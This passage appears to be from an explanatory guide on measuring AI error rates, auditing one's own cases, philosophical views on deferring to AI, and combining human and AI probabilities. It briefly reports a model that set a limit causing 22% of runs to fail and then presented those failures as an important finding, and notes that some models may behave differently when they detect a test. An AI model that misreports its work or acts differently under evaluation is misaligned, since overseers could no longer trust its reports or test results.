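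Estimating error rates for narrower groups of cases can change which cases are worth checking. Suppose the AI gets 32 of 800 routine cases wrong (4%) and 68 of 200 unusual ones wrong (34%), for an overall error rate of 10%. Applying the $20 check to all 1,000 cases saves a net $20,000. Applying it only to the unusual ones saves a net $23,200, because the error rate for routine cases is below the 5% break-even rate.

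Smaller groups give less precise estimates. If a test of 100 cases finds 3 errors in 80 routine cases and 7 in 20 unusual ones, the 95% Wilson intervals for the error rates are 1.3% to 10.5% and 18% to 57%. These intervals are enough to justify checking the unusual cases but not to settle what to do with the routine ones. A person should also choose the groups before looking at the errors, because if they divide 100 cases in twenty different ways, some group will probably look bad by chance.

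An obvious way to group cases is by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one number, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. But on the software engineering tests alone, Fable scored 167 and Astra 164, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Language can matter too, as chatbots' lower accuracy on Hindi news showed.

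The wording of a question may matter as much as the question itself. An AI might answer a neutral question correctly but go along with a mistake in a leading one. The technical setup can also have a large effect. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reported that Astra scored 62.7% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the test's standard setup but 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's models. A person should therefore base their estimate of the error rate on the version, tools and style of question they will use.

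### When the cases change

*Distribution shift* means that the cases an AI handles in use differ from those used to train or test it. In the dengue experiment, for example, the unbalanced AI's error rate rose from 5.0% on its training cases to 26.8% on a test set with equal numbers of the three diseases. AIs often do somewhat better on cases they have already seen, but that probably explains little of the increase, because the balanced AI's error rate rose only from 17.2% to 18.1%.

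A change in the mix of cases is the easiest kind of shift to correct for. If half of the next 1,000 cases are unusual, the AI in the running example will make about 20 errors in the routine half and 170 in the unusual half. Its overall error rate rises from 10% to 19%, although its accuracy on each kind of case hasn't changed. Anyone who knows the error rate for each group and the new mix can calculate the new overall rate without further testing.

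That correction fails if the error rates within the groups change. Fraudsters may invent a new trick that makes "routine" applications harder to judge, or the provider may replace the model. Someone then has to grade new cases, because people often fail to notice when an advisor gets worse. The conformal guarantees discussed below can also fail after such changes.

### Benchmarks and real work

A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmark scores can overstate how well an AI does real work. Benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train AIs for them, much as schools teach to a test. Many benchmarks also measure progress over earlier AIs rather than performance against people.

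Hong and colleagues instead tested AIs on the work of their own employer, the research group Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models each got 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic or planning an experiment, with about as much context as a new employee would have. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help. Staff graded the results against the standards they apply to each other. The two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of these standards on average.

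Hong and colleagues write that a human who submitted any of the AIs' work would have had it rejected or sent back for revision, so the 65% figure is not the share that was usable. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues did drop one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt.

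*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for six newer models. None met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index. A high score on the index therefore didn't mean that an AI could take over this kind of work.

Epoch's results may not carry over to other workplaces either. The October round had only 11 tasks, so a different selection could have changed the scores considerably. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but found it weak at software engineering.

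Another reason to distrust test results is that some models seem to detect tests and may behave differently in them. If a model makes fewer errors in what looks like a test, its measured error rate will be too low. Using real cases in their usual form makes a test harder to recognise, though it may not remove the problem.

### Auditing one's own cases

The most direct way to find the error rate that applies is to measure it. Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job* recommends picking tasks that people really do in their jobs, seeing how well AI does them and repeating the test regularly. For advice with right and wrong answers, an audit could work like this:

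1. Decide which cases to include and what counts as an error. This matters most for long answers. If an AI gets each fact right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all ten facts in a report right only about 60% of the time.
2. Draw a random sample of recent cases. The ones people remember won't do, because they tend to be the AI's most striking successes and failures.
3. Have someone establish the right answer to each case without seeing the AI's answer, which might influence them.
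4. Compare the two sets of answers, count the errors and calculate the Wilson interval.

The grader has to be more accurate than the person who normally decides. In the running example, a person who treated their own answers as correct would count all 220 disagreements as AI errors and estimate an error rate of 22% instead of the true 10%. Looking up the right answer only in the disagreements would give 6%, because it would miss the 40 cases in which the person and the AI are both wrong. A better grader might take more time, consult an expert panel or check what happened later, such as whether a borrower repaid.

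Some work has no single right answer, but a grader can compare it with a professional's. The Remote Labor Index does this for freelance projects such as architecture and video editing. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the paid professional in 15.8% of projects. The best AI at the index's launch did so in 2.5%, so results from an older model can go out of date quickly.

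A person can combine a small audit of their own cases with the published error rate. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that amounts to adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to the test results. A person can extend this by adding more imaginary cases to represent the published figure. Suppose the published error rate is 10%, and they decide to count it as 20 of their own cases, 2 of them errors. If their audit then finds 10 errors in 50 cases, the combined estimate is 12 in 70, or about 17%. They have to judge how many cases the published figure is worth, and the number should be small if the published test was very different from their own work.

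Later audits can show whether the error rate has risen. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of a handbook from the US standards institute, gives a formula for the number of cases needed:

n = ((a√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

Here p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ is the higher one that the audit should detect. The value of a sets the chance of a false alarm, and b sets the chance of detecting a real rise (the test's *power*). For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, a is 1.645 and b is 0.842. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% then takes about 70 cases. A 90% chance of detection takes 102. Smaller changes and rarer errors take many more cases, about 250 for a rise from 10% to 15% and about 800 for a rise from 1% to 2%.

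With 70 cases, a simple rule is to raise the alarm at 12 or more errors. If the error rate is still 10%, a false alarm occurs 4.4% of the time. If the rate has risen to 20%, the rule detects the rise 77% of the time, slightly less than the intended 80% because the formula is approximate. Someone who runs this audit every month has about a 42% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the AI never gets worse, so they should grade a second sample before they stop using the AI.

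## Replacing one's own judgement or adding the advice to it

If an audit shows that the AI judges a person's cases better than the person does, the person still has to decide how much their own opinion and reasons should count in each case. Philosophers have debated the same question about human experts. *Preemptionists* think an expert's verdict should replace the person's own reasons. Supporters of the *total-evidence view* think the verdict is one more reason, often a very strong one, to weigh together with the person's own.

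### The track-record argument

Preemptionism comes from the philosophy of law, where Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's orders replace a person's own assessment of what to do. Linda Zagzebski later extended the idea to beliefs. The main argument for preemptionism is about track records, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) applies that argument to AI.

A person who knows that an expert is right more often than they are would do better to defer every time than to make up their own mind first and then give the expert's answer extra weight. If they only give it extra weight, they will sometimes still choose their own answer over the expert's. They can expect to do worse in those cases, because when two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, the better one is usually right. In all other cases they end up with the expert's answer and do exactly as well as the expert.

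In the running example, a person who kept their own answer whenever they felt sure of it would get 865 answers right, 35 fewer than if they had always followed the AI.

But Raz assumed that the person has no other relevant information. Someone who has met the loan applicant in 56 of the disagreements has some, and gets 924 right by overriding the AI only in those cases. Jennifer Lackey, who defends the total-evidence view, suggests deferring except when one is certain that the expert is wrong. This works if certainty is as good a guide to the expert's mistakes as having met the applicant, but leads to more mistakes if it is no better a guide than feeling sure.

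Bokros, who judges the two views purely by how accurate they make people's beliefs, replies that someone who can reliably spot an expert's mistakes on a question is the better judge of that question, so the expert was never an authority on it. On this reasoning, the person is the authority in the 56 cases and the AI is the authority in the other disagreements. Deferring to the better judge each time gives 924 right answers, the same number as following the total-evidence view would give.

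The reply works, but the person still has to do the hard part, which is working out whether they or the AI is the better judge of the case in front of them. They need their own evidence for that. The reference-class problem arises again here, because the AI judges better than the person across all 1,000 cases but worse across these 56.

Bokros also accepts that people are rarely certain who the better judge is, and suggests weighting each opinion by the probability that its holder is the better judge. Suppose a person is 95% sure that the AI is the better judge. If the AI puts the chance of repayment at 90% and the person puts it at 30%, the weighted estimate is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30% = 87%. Strictly speaking, this favours the total-evidence view, because the person's opinion still counts, but it lowers the AI's estimate by only three percentage points, which would rarely change a decision.

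### What the advisor has already considered

Preemptionists have a second argument, which doesn't depend on track records. Constantin and Grundmann argue in *Epistemic Authority* that an expert's verdict gives a person reason to believe that someone has already evaluated their evidence, and done it better. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann compares this to seeing red widgets and then learning that a red light is shining on them. The light isn't evidence that the widgets are another colour, but their red appearance is no longer a reason to think they are red.

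A person who adds their own reasons to an AI's advice may count those reasons twice. Suppose an AI estimates a 20% chance that a borrower will default, or odds of 1 to 4. The loan officer knows that the borrower missed a payment last year, which is twice as common among borrowers who default as among otherwise similar borrowers who repay. If the AI had no record of the missed payment, the officer should double the odds to 2 to 4, which makes the chance of default 33%. If the AI's estimate already took the missed payment into account, the chance is still 20%.

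So the preemptionist's advice depends on the assumption that the advisor has considered the person's reasons. Grundmann writes that experts have typically considered all the relevant evidence, including whatever the layperson has. That is plausible for a doctor who has examined and questioned a patient, but much less so for an AI that is given only a scan or an application form. Lange warns that an AI's general success may lead users to assume it has taken their reasons into account when it hasn't.

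The philosopher Adam Elga has proposed a sensible rule that people who have evidence an expert lacks should believe what the expert would believe given that evidence. A chatbot user can sometimes follow this rule by adding the missing fact to the question, preferably in neutral words, and asking again. A loan officer whose model accepts only certain inputs has to estimate how much the fact matters.

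A weakness of the total-evidence view is that it assumes people can tell when their own reasons add something. Suppose an amateur detective finds a clue that the police have missed. It seems to point to one suspect, but the chief inspector, who has the whole file, suspects another. Considered with the rest of the file, the clue might mean something quite different. The amateur has new evidence but may not be able to judge what it shows, and could easily do worse by acting on it than by trusting the inspector. People who override an AI face the same difficulty, and the experiments discussed later suggest that they often do so in the wrong cases.

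Katherine Dormandy objects that preemptionists discard even the reasons that agree with the expert's verdict. If the expert turns out to have faked her qualifications, someone who kept their own reasons still has grounds for their belief. This is a good argument for remembering one's reasons, but a person can remember them without counting them twice.

### Advice that seems absurd

Suppose a doctor who has always given good advice tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. The patient should obviously refuse, but Lackey argues that a preemptionist cannot explain why, because if the doctor's verdict has replaced all the patient's own reasons, the patient has no reason left to reject it.

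Zagzebski answers that the patient can be surer that the pills would be harmful than that the doctor is a reliable guide. Bokros adds that if the patient is 99% sure of the doctor's superior judgement but 99.9999% sure that nobody should take so many pills, they should give up the first belief and keep the second. Grundmann thinks Zagzebski's answer fails and offers another. In his version of preemptionism, an expert's verdict replaces only reasons that belong to the expert's field, so a person can still reject absurd advice on other grounds. For instance, a patient needs no medical training to see that nobody could swallow 4,000 pills an hour, which is more than one a second.

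Grundmann also points out that some claims seem absurd but are true. If someone added 12 metres to a rope that fits tightly around the equator and held it at an even height all the way round, it would be 1.9 metres above the ground. Most people guess that the gap would be almost nothing. A person who rejected every AI answer that seemed absurd to them would reject this correct one.

Neither side of the debate gives much weight to the option of checking the answer. A circle's radius is its circumference divided by 2π, so the extra 12 metres of rope add 12 / 2π metres, or about 1.9 metres, to the radius. An answer that seems absurd is more likely than most to be wrong, so it is worth checking, especially when the check is this quick.

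### When to stop deferring to an AI

Lange accepts that the track-record argument is especially appealing for AI, because some systems are so accurate in narrow fields, but thinks that AI makes the usual problems with preemptionism worse. AIs don't hesitate or show self-doubt as people do, so users may miss the signs that something is wrong. AI systems that select what people read can keep them from finding reasons to doubt the AI. And a doctor who drops their own reasoning in favour of an unexplained verdict gets no new reasoning in return. (The first and third points apply less to current chatbots, which often express doubt and explain their answers, though this helps only if the doubts and explanations are a good guide to when they are wrong.)

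Lange therefore proposes a version of the total-evidence view. People should defer by default to an AI with a well-established advantage over them, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

1. The question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the AI.
2. There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees with it.
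4. The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

In all other situations, the user defers to the advisor, and their own reasons don't affect the answer. A preemptionist like Grundmann would do much the same, so the two views differ less in practice than in theory.

The four conditions are useful warnings, but they don't settle what to do next. In the previous section, the AI was wrong in 34% of unusual cases. A person who would get half of those cases wrong should still prefer the AI's answer to their own, though they may want to check it. Weak evidence can also easily meet the fourth condition. For instance, the AI didn't consider how sure the person felt, but that feeling was too weak a clue to justify overriding the AI.

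The third condition can make a person's ordinary judgement valuable even if they know nothing new. Suppose two AIs, each right 90% of the time, give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. If their errors are unrelated, the 9 to 1 odds for each answer cancel out. If a person who is right 80% of the time then judges the question, and their errors are unrelated to the AIs' errors, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the answer they choose.

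Lange thinks that few current AI systems qualify for default deference, which would require sustained accuracy in their field, ongoing reliability checks and some way for users to notice when one of the four conditions applies. Narrow medical-imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical validation come close. This standard is reasonable for routine deference, but people without a better option can still gain from following an AI that falls short of it, as with the printer suggestion that was worth trying even though it worked 30% of the time.

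Lange also argues that experts who always defer may lose their skills and then be unable to step in when the AI fails. This is a good reason for them to keep forming their own judgements, but not necessarily to act on them. A radiologist can stay in practice by reading each scan before seeing the AI's answer, and still follow the AI when the two disagree.

People may also want more from an expert than right answers. Christoph Jäger criticises Zagzebski's view in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) and prefers a "Socratic" authority, who helps people weigh their own reasons better. Students need this help, since copying correct answers from an AI teaches them very little.

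### Letting the expert decide

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose in *Deference Done Better* that a person defers to an expert if, for any decision, the person would rather use the expert's probabilities than their own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. The person keeps their own goals and takes only the probabilities from the expert.

They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call *total trust*. Take any quantity X and any threshold t. If the person learns only that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, their own estimate should then be at least t as well:

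E(X | expert's estimate of X ≥ t) ≥ t

Likewise, if the person learns that the expert's estimate is at most t, their own estimate should be at most t. To apply the condition to an event such as rain, let X be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The expected value of X is then the probability of rain.

People usually want to defer only on some questions. Dorst and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. *Local trust* applies the same condition only to quantities that depend on the question at hand.

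Suppose a person thinks the chance of rain on any given day is 40%. They also know a forecaster's long-run record, which looks like this for every 100 days:

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Share of days with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 75% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 25% | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0% |

When the forecaster says 75%, the person should believe 70%, because she is slightly overconfident at that level. They should still trust her about rain in the local sense. It rains on 83% of days when she forecasts at least 75% (30 of 36) and on 16% of days when she forecasts at most 25% (10 of 64). The condition for local trust also holds at every other threshold.

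To see why this makes her worth deferring to, imagine a daily bet that pays $7 if it rains and costs $18 if it doesn't. By the threshold rule for acting on advice, the bet is worth taking if the chance of rain is above 18/25, or 72%. There are three ways to decide:

- Using their own 40%, the person always refuses and wins nothing.
- Using the forecaster's probabilities, they bet on the 36 days with a forecast of 75% or 100%. They win $210 on the 30 rainy days and lose $108 on the six dry ones, for a gain of $102.
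- Using their own updated probabilities, they bet only on the 16 days with a forecast of 100% and gain $112.

The forecaster's probabilities would do at least as well as the person's 40% for any other bet on rain. Someone who sticks to 40% must accept a given bet every day or refuse it every day. The forecaster accepts it only on days when her forecast is high enough. It rains often enough on those days to make the bet worthwhile, and too rarely on the days when she refuses.

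The person can therefore prefer the forecaster's probabilities to their original 40% and still improve on her probabilities after hearing the forecast. Preemptionists are right that she is the better judge, but the person still has something to add, as supporters of the total-evidence view say. The extra $10 comes from knowing how often it rains when she says 75%, not from looking at the clouds, and an audit provides that kind of knowledge.

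Learning this takes a lot of data. If it rained on 14 of only 20 days with a 75% forecast, the 95% Wilson interval for the true share of rainy days would run from 48% to 85%. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points on either side takes over 300 such days. Without a record of that size, the person would do better to use the 75% as given.

Total trust also requires more than good average accuracy. Suppose it had stayed dry on one of the 16 days when the forecaster was certain of rain. By the usual measures, her forecasts would still be far more accurate than the person's constant 40%. But if both were offered a daily bet that pays $1 if it rains and costs $19 if it doesn't, the forecaster would accept it on all 16 days, winning $15 and losing $19, while the person would refuse and lose nothing. Dorst and colleagues prove that total trust requires the person to expect the expert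 to be more accurate on every reasonable measure. An AI that is sometimes wrong when it claims to be 100% sure therefore doesn't deserve total trust, even if its overall error rate is very low.

### Why trust need not mean copying

Philosophers have often described deference as adopting the expert's exact probability, a principle known as *Reflection*. By that standard, the person in the rain example doesn't defer to the forecaster, because they put the chance of rain at 70% when she puts it at 75%.

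The difference between local and global trust explains how this can be rational. Suppose the $7 bet applies only on days when her forecast is 75%. She would accept it and lose $10 over the 20 days, so the person should not let her decide. This bet depends on her forecast as well as on the weather, and she is an expert only on the weather. If the person trusted her on every question, including how reliable her own forecasts are, they would have to believe 75% when she did. (This assumes that she has no doubt about her own expertise.)

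Reflection, which requires matching an expert's probabilities exactly, also fails for experts who doubt their own expertise. Suppose a forecaster is only 80% sure that she is the best in town. Someone who assumes, for the sake of argument, that she is the best must then be 100% sure of it, so they cannot also match her 80%. Total trust doesn't require an exact match, so a person can defer to experts who doubt themselves.

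When Dorst and colleagues published their theory of local trust, they had proved that preferring an expert's decisions on a question implies local trust, but had only conjectured the reverse. The argument above is enough for simple bets on a yes-or-no question, such as whether it will rain.

### Experts and instruments

Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI is comparable to a human expert. In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, Boisseau (2026) criticises the idea that people should trust an AI as blindly as laypeople trust experts, just because the workings of both are partly hidden. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply that the comparison is meant to show only that an AI can be a source of authority and trust, and that something can be both an instrument and an expert. Duede argues that belief in the reliability of deep learning,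 the technique behind most modern AI, is justified differently from trust in either instruments or experts. *Experts or Authorities* (2024) denies that AI can have genuine expertise, which it ties to understanding, and opposes the view that people are obliged to rely on a highly accurate AI.

Whether to follow an AI's advice doesn't depend on who is right. A thermometer doesn't understand fever, but its reading is still better than a guess based on touching someone's forehead. Dorst and colleagues count a person's current evidence and the objective chances as "experts", although neither understands anything.

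The comparison with human experts and instruments matters more for how a person finds out what an AI can do. A human expert has training, colleagues and a reputation to lose, and a patient can usually assume that a doctor will ask about anything important. People learn to trust an instrument by testing it on known cases, and they don't expect a thermometer to detect a rash. They may trust an AI that writes like a doctor as they would trust a doctor, even though it has earned only the kind of trust they give an instrument. It is therefore safer to judge the AI's abilities as one would an instrument's, by measuring its error rate and finding out what information it had.

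## Combining two imperfect judgements

Deferring to the better judge means ignoring whatever the other one knows. If a person and an AI can both express their confidence as a probability, combining the two probabilities can sometimes produce a better estimate than either one alone.

### Multiplying the odds

Suppose an AI is 60% sure that the answer to a question is A, and a person is 80% sure that it is B. Assume that both are well calibrated, that A and B were equally likely to begin with, and that the AI's and the person's errors are *independent given the truth*. This means that once we know the right answer, learning that the AI got it wrong doesn't change how likely it is that the person did too.

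Under these assumptions, Bayes' rule combines the two judgements by multiplying their odds. The AI's odds for B are 40 to 60, or 2 to 3, and the person's are 4 to 1. The product is 8 to 3, which gives B a probability of 8/11, or about 73%. If the AI had also been 60% sure of B, the product would have been 6 to 1, or about 86%, which is higher than either party's own figure. That is reasonable because two judges with separate evidence for the same answer have more evidence together than either has alone.

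If the two answers were not equally likely at the start, the person also has to divide the product by the starting odds, because both estimates already include them. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and a doctor and an AI each put one patient's chance of having it at 20%. Their odds are 1 to 4 each and the starting odds are 1 to 9, so the combined odds are (1/4 × 1/4) / (1/9), or 9 to 16, which is a 36% chance. The doctor and the AI each found something that made the disease more likely, so together they have more reason to suspect it than either has alone. Averaging their estimates would give 20%.

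### Evidence counted twice

The independence assumption often fails, and using the formula can then do real damage. Suppose half of a bank's applicants would default. For each applicant, a loan officer has a credit report, which is right two times in three, and an interview, which is right three times in four. The two sources err independently. When they conflict, the officer should go with the interview, because odds of 3 to 1 outweigh odds of 2 to 1. With this rule, the officer gets 75% of cases right.

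The bank then adds an AI that sees only the credit report. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but they tell the officer nothing new. If the officer multiplies their own odds by the AI's, they count the credit report twice. The report's odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1, which outweighs the interview. The officer now follows the credit report whenever it conflicts with the interview, and their accuracy falls from 75% to 67%.

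In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this mistake *correlation neglect*. Good's theorem about free information doesn't apply here because the officer isn't updating correctly. In their model, the benefit of AI advice is the value of its new information minus the loss from using the advice badly. If the person and the AI have little evidence in common, advice helps even someone who double-counts the shared evidence. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes that person's decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. With a large overlap, it is better to let either the person or the AI decide alone.

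Someone who knew how much evidence they shared with the AI could correct for the overlap by dividing the product by the odds that the shared evidence alone supports. In the bank's case, this would cancel the AI's advice and return the officer to 75%. But people rarely know how much of a chatbot's confidence comes from facts they have already considered.

A more accurate AI doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because it may make fuller use of the same evidence as the person. Nalisnick and colleagues used distorted photographs to test a combination method that assumes independence. The human labels came from real people who saw the same images as the AI, and the best-calibrated version of the AI never gave the best combined predictions. They also tested the method on skin lesions. The AI saw only the image, while a simulated human knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location,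 and here the best-calibrated AI did give the best combined predictions.

The errors in the running example are not independent either. If they were, the person and the AI would both be wrong in 20 of the 1,000 cases (0.2 × 0.1), but they are both wrong in 40. When the two agree, they are wrong in 5.1% of cases, whereas a person who assumed independence would expect 2.7%.

### When a second judge adds something

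How much a pair can gain depends on how accurate the two judges are and how closely their judgements are correlated. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out the relationship for judges who give each possible answer a score that is partly noise. For a yes-or-no question, it comes down to a short formula. Convert the human's accuracy and the machine's accuracy to numbers of standard deviations on a normal curve, h and m (0.52 for 70%, 0.84 for 80% and 1.28 for 90%). Let ρ be the correlation between their scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The best possible combination then has an accuracy, in the same units, of

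√((h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²))

The table converts the results back to percentages:

| Accuracy of the two judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 88% | 84% | 82% |
| 90% and 80% | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| 90% and 70% | 92% | 90% | 92% |

Combining the scores of two equally good judges always improves accuracy, and the gain is largest when their scores are unrelated. A judge who is right 80% of the time can help one who is right 90% of the time, but if their scores have a correlation of 0.4, the gain is only about one percentage point. At the same correlation, a judge who is right 70% of the time adds practically nothing to the 90% judge's accuracy.

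The 92% in the bottom right corner follows from the formula, though it looks like a mistake. If the same blur in a photo distorts both judges' scores, you can use the weaker judge's score to estimate how much of the stronger judge's score is noise. This requires knowing the correlation quite precisely, so most people shouldn't count on it.

Steyvers and colleagues also collected 28,997 classifications of distorted images from 145 people and compared them with those of five image-recognition systems. The correlation between a human and a machine was about 0.4, against about 0.7 between two humans and a similar figure between two machines. The researchers tested whether a human and a machine together could beat both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. Mixed pairs did so only if the human and the machine were about equally accurate, although a mixed pair could sometimes beat a pair of machines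 that were each more accurate than the human. Asking people whether their confidence was low, medium or high also helped, raising the accuracy of mixed pairs on the most distorted images from 73.8% to 74.8%.

Those image classifiers are old, but newer systems also make partly different mistakes from people. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared the majority answers of three human raters with those of recent language models on safety-related judgements. The humans were right 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%, and the correlation between their errors was 0.41. Someone who always chose the right answer when either the humans or the AI gave it would have scored about 78%.

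*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) traces such differences to two sources. *Information asymmetry* means one party has information the other lacks. *Capability asymmetry* means the parties are good at different things even when they have the same information. The researchers ran an experiment on each.

In the experiment on information, 101 participants estimated house prices, saw an AI's estimates and then gave final ones. The AI's estimates were based on facts such as each house's size and location, and were off by $163,080 on average. Participants given only the same facts were off by $160,095 in their final estimates, which was not a clear improvement on the AI. Those who also saw a photo of each house were off by $148,009. Without the AI's help, the participants with photos were off by $200,510, much worse than the AI, but they could still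 improve its estimates because the photos gave them information it lacked.

In the experiment on capability, 144 participants classified 15 distorted images with the help of one of two AIs, each of which got 26.7% of them wrong. Hemmer and colleagues had trained one AI in the usual way and the other, the complementary AI, to do well on images that people find hard. Participants got about 30% wrong on their own, 24.7% with the ordinary AI and 14.6% with the complementary one. This result probably exaggerates what such training can achieve, because the researchers chose the 15 images so that the two AIs would have equal error rates. On the full test set, the complementary AI got 33.8% wrong and the ordinary one 26.7%.

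### The No Free Lunch theorem

One might hope to find a rule for combining probabilities that is safe whenever both parties are well calibrated. The theorem by Peng and colleagues rules this out for yes-or-no answers. To be sure of never doing worse than the least accurate party, a fixed rule must always give the same party's answer, except possibly when another party is completely certain. (The rule also has some freedom when the favoured party is at exactly 50%, but that makes no difference to accuracy.)

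A small case shows how a sensible rule can fail. Suppose an AI and a doctor each judge whether 34 patients have a disease, and 17 of them do:

| Patients | Have the disease | AI's probability | Doctor's probability | Who is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 60% | 20% | AI only |
| 2 | No | 60% | 0% | Doctor only |
| 12 | No | 0% | 20% | Both |
| 3 | No | 80% | 40% | Doctor only |
| 2 | Yes | 100% | 40% | AI only |
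| 12 | Yes | 80% | 100% | Both |

The AI and the doctor are both perfectly calibrated. For example, of the five patients the AI gives a 60% probability of disease, three have it. Each gets 29 patients right. Suppose the hospital multiplies their odds. For the three patients in the top row, this gives a 27% chance of disease, so the rule predicts no disease and is wrong all three times. For the three in the fourth row, it gives 73%, as in the example at the start of this section, and is again wrong all three times. It gets the other 28 patients right, one fewer than either the AI or the doctor alone. Averaging the probabilities or following whoever is more confident gets the same 28 right.

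In the top row, the doctor gives 15 patients a 20% chance of having the disease, but the AI has ruled it out in 12 of them. The AI gives five patients a 60% chance, and the doctor has ruled it out in two of them. The same three patients are left in both groups, and all three have the disease. A 20% from the doctor and a 60% from the AI are therefore conclusive evidence of disease when combined, although they look like weak evidence against it.

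Changing the rule to answer "yes" at 60% and 20% would fix this table, but one can easily construct another in which the same two probabilities always go with a healthy patient. The proof generalises this construction. If a rule doesn't always follow the AI, it overrules the AI at some pair of probabilities, so one can construct a set of cases, like the top half of the table, in which the rule does worse than the AI and no better than the doctor. If the rule doesn't always follow the doctor either, one can construct another set, like the bottom half, in which it does worse than the doctor and no better than the AI. Pooling the two sets keeps the AI and the doctor calibrated and leaves the rule worse than both.

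The exception for certainty lets the two parties work together in a limited way. A calibrated party who gives a probability of 0% or 100% is always right, so the other can safely defer. If the AI decides about the 34 patients but the doctor overrules it whenever she is certain, they get 31 right. This is why Peng and colleagues allow one party to correct the other's obvious errors. A doctor might, for example, step in only when the AI has clearly received the wrong patient's scan. This resembles Lackey's advice to defer except when one is certain that the expert is wrong. Being 95% sure is not enough, because even a calibrated party may be right far less than 95% of the time when the other disagrees.

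A rule for combining probabilities may do well in most settings and badly in a few, so the theorem doesn't show that combining them usually fails. It also concerns only the accuracy of yes-or-no answers. If the goal is to keep the squared error of the probabilities low, a simple average never has a larger error than the less accurate party.

### Learning from joint records

The hospital could avoid the failure if it had a record of the AI's probabilities, the doctor's probabilities and the true diagnoses for the same patients. It would then know to answer "yes" when the AI gives 60% and the doctor gives 20%, and could get all 34 right. The theorem covers only rules fixed without such joint data. Someone auditing an AI on their own cases can collect the data with little extra work by writing down their answer and how sure they are before looking at the AI's answer.

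Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) used joint data to learn how much weight to give each party's confidence in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. In one test, neuroscientists and language models had to pick which of two versions of a study's abstract reported the real results. The models were slightly more accurate than the humans, but adding a human improved every team of models. When the researchers ignored how confident each party was, adding a human no longer reliably helped. They had deliberately chosen models that were not far better than the humans, so a much stronger AI might gain less from a human partner.

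Without data on how a forecaster's and an AI's estimates jointly relate to the truth, it is hard to be sure that the AI's estimates will help. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a forecaster who doesn't know exactly how good an AI is but assumes that its estimates have some relationship to the truth. If the AI tends to guess too high when the forecaster guesses too low, the forecaster can guarantee an improvement by giving the AI's estimates a small weight. If the two tend to err in the same direction, a guarantee requires a better AI or a worse forecaster, in proportion to how strongly their errors are correlated. If the forecaster knows the full statistical relationship between both estimates and the truth, any new information from the AI can help.

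Byun and Wilder found that humans and language models tended to err in the same direction on real forecasting and social-science questions. Telling the models to focus on factors that other forecasters might have missed reduced this correlation but did not consistently remove it.

### When calibrated confidence misleads

An AI's confidence can be well calibrated and still point the wrong way for someone who knows more about the case. Suppose an AI estimates each loan applicant's chance of repaying from the income they report. It gives 100 applicants an 80% chance and another 100 a 60% chance, and it is perfectly calibrated. A loan officer has also looked at their payslips and feels confident about some applicants and doubtful about others:

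| AI's estimate | Officer's view | Applicants | Repay | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Confident | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| 80% | Doubtful | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 60% | Confident | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| 60% | Doubtful | 80 | 44 | 55% |

Among applicants the officer doubts, those the AI puts at 80% are less likely to repay than those it puts at 60%. This could happen if the officer's doubts are mostly about forged payslips, since forgers tend to claim high incomes. If the officer wants to approve everyone who is more likely than not to repay, they should approve the applicants they doubt at 60% and reject those at 80%, which hardly anyone would think of doing. An officer who treats a higher estimate as a better sign can make at most 140 right decisions out of 200, while the best policy gives 144.

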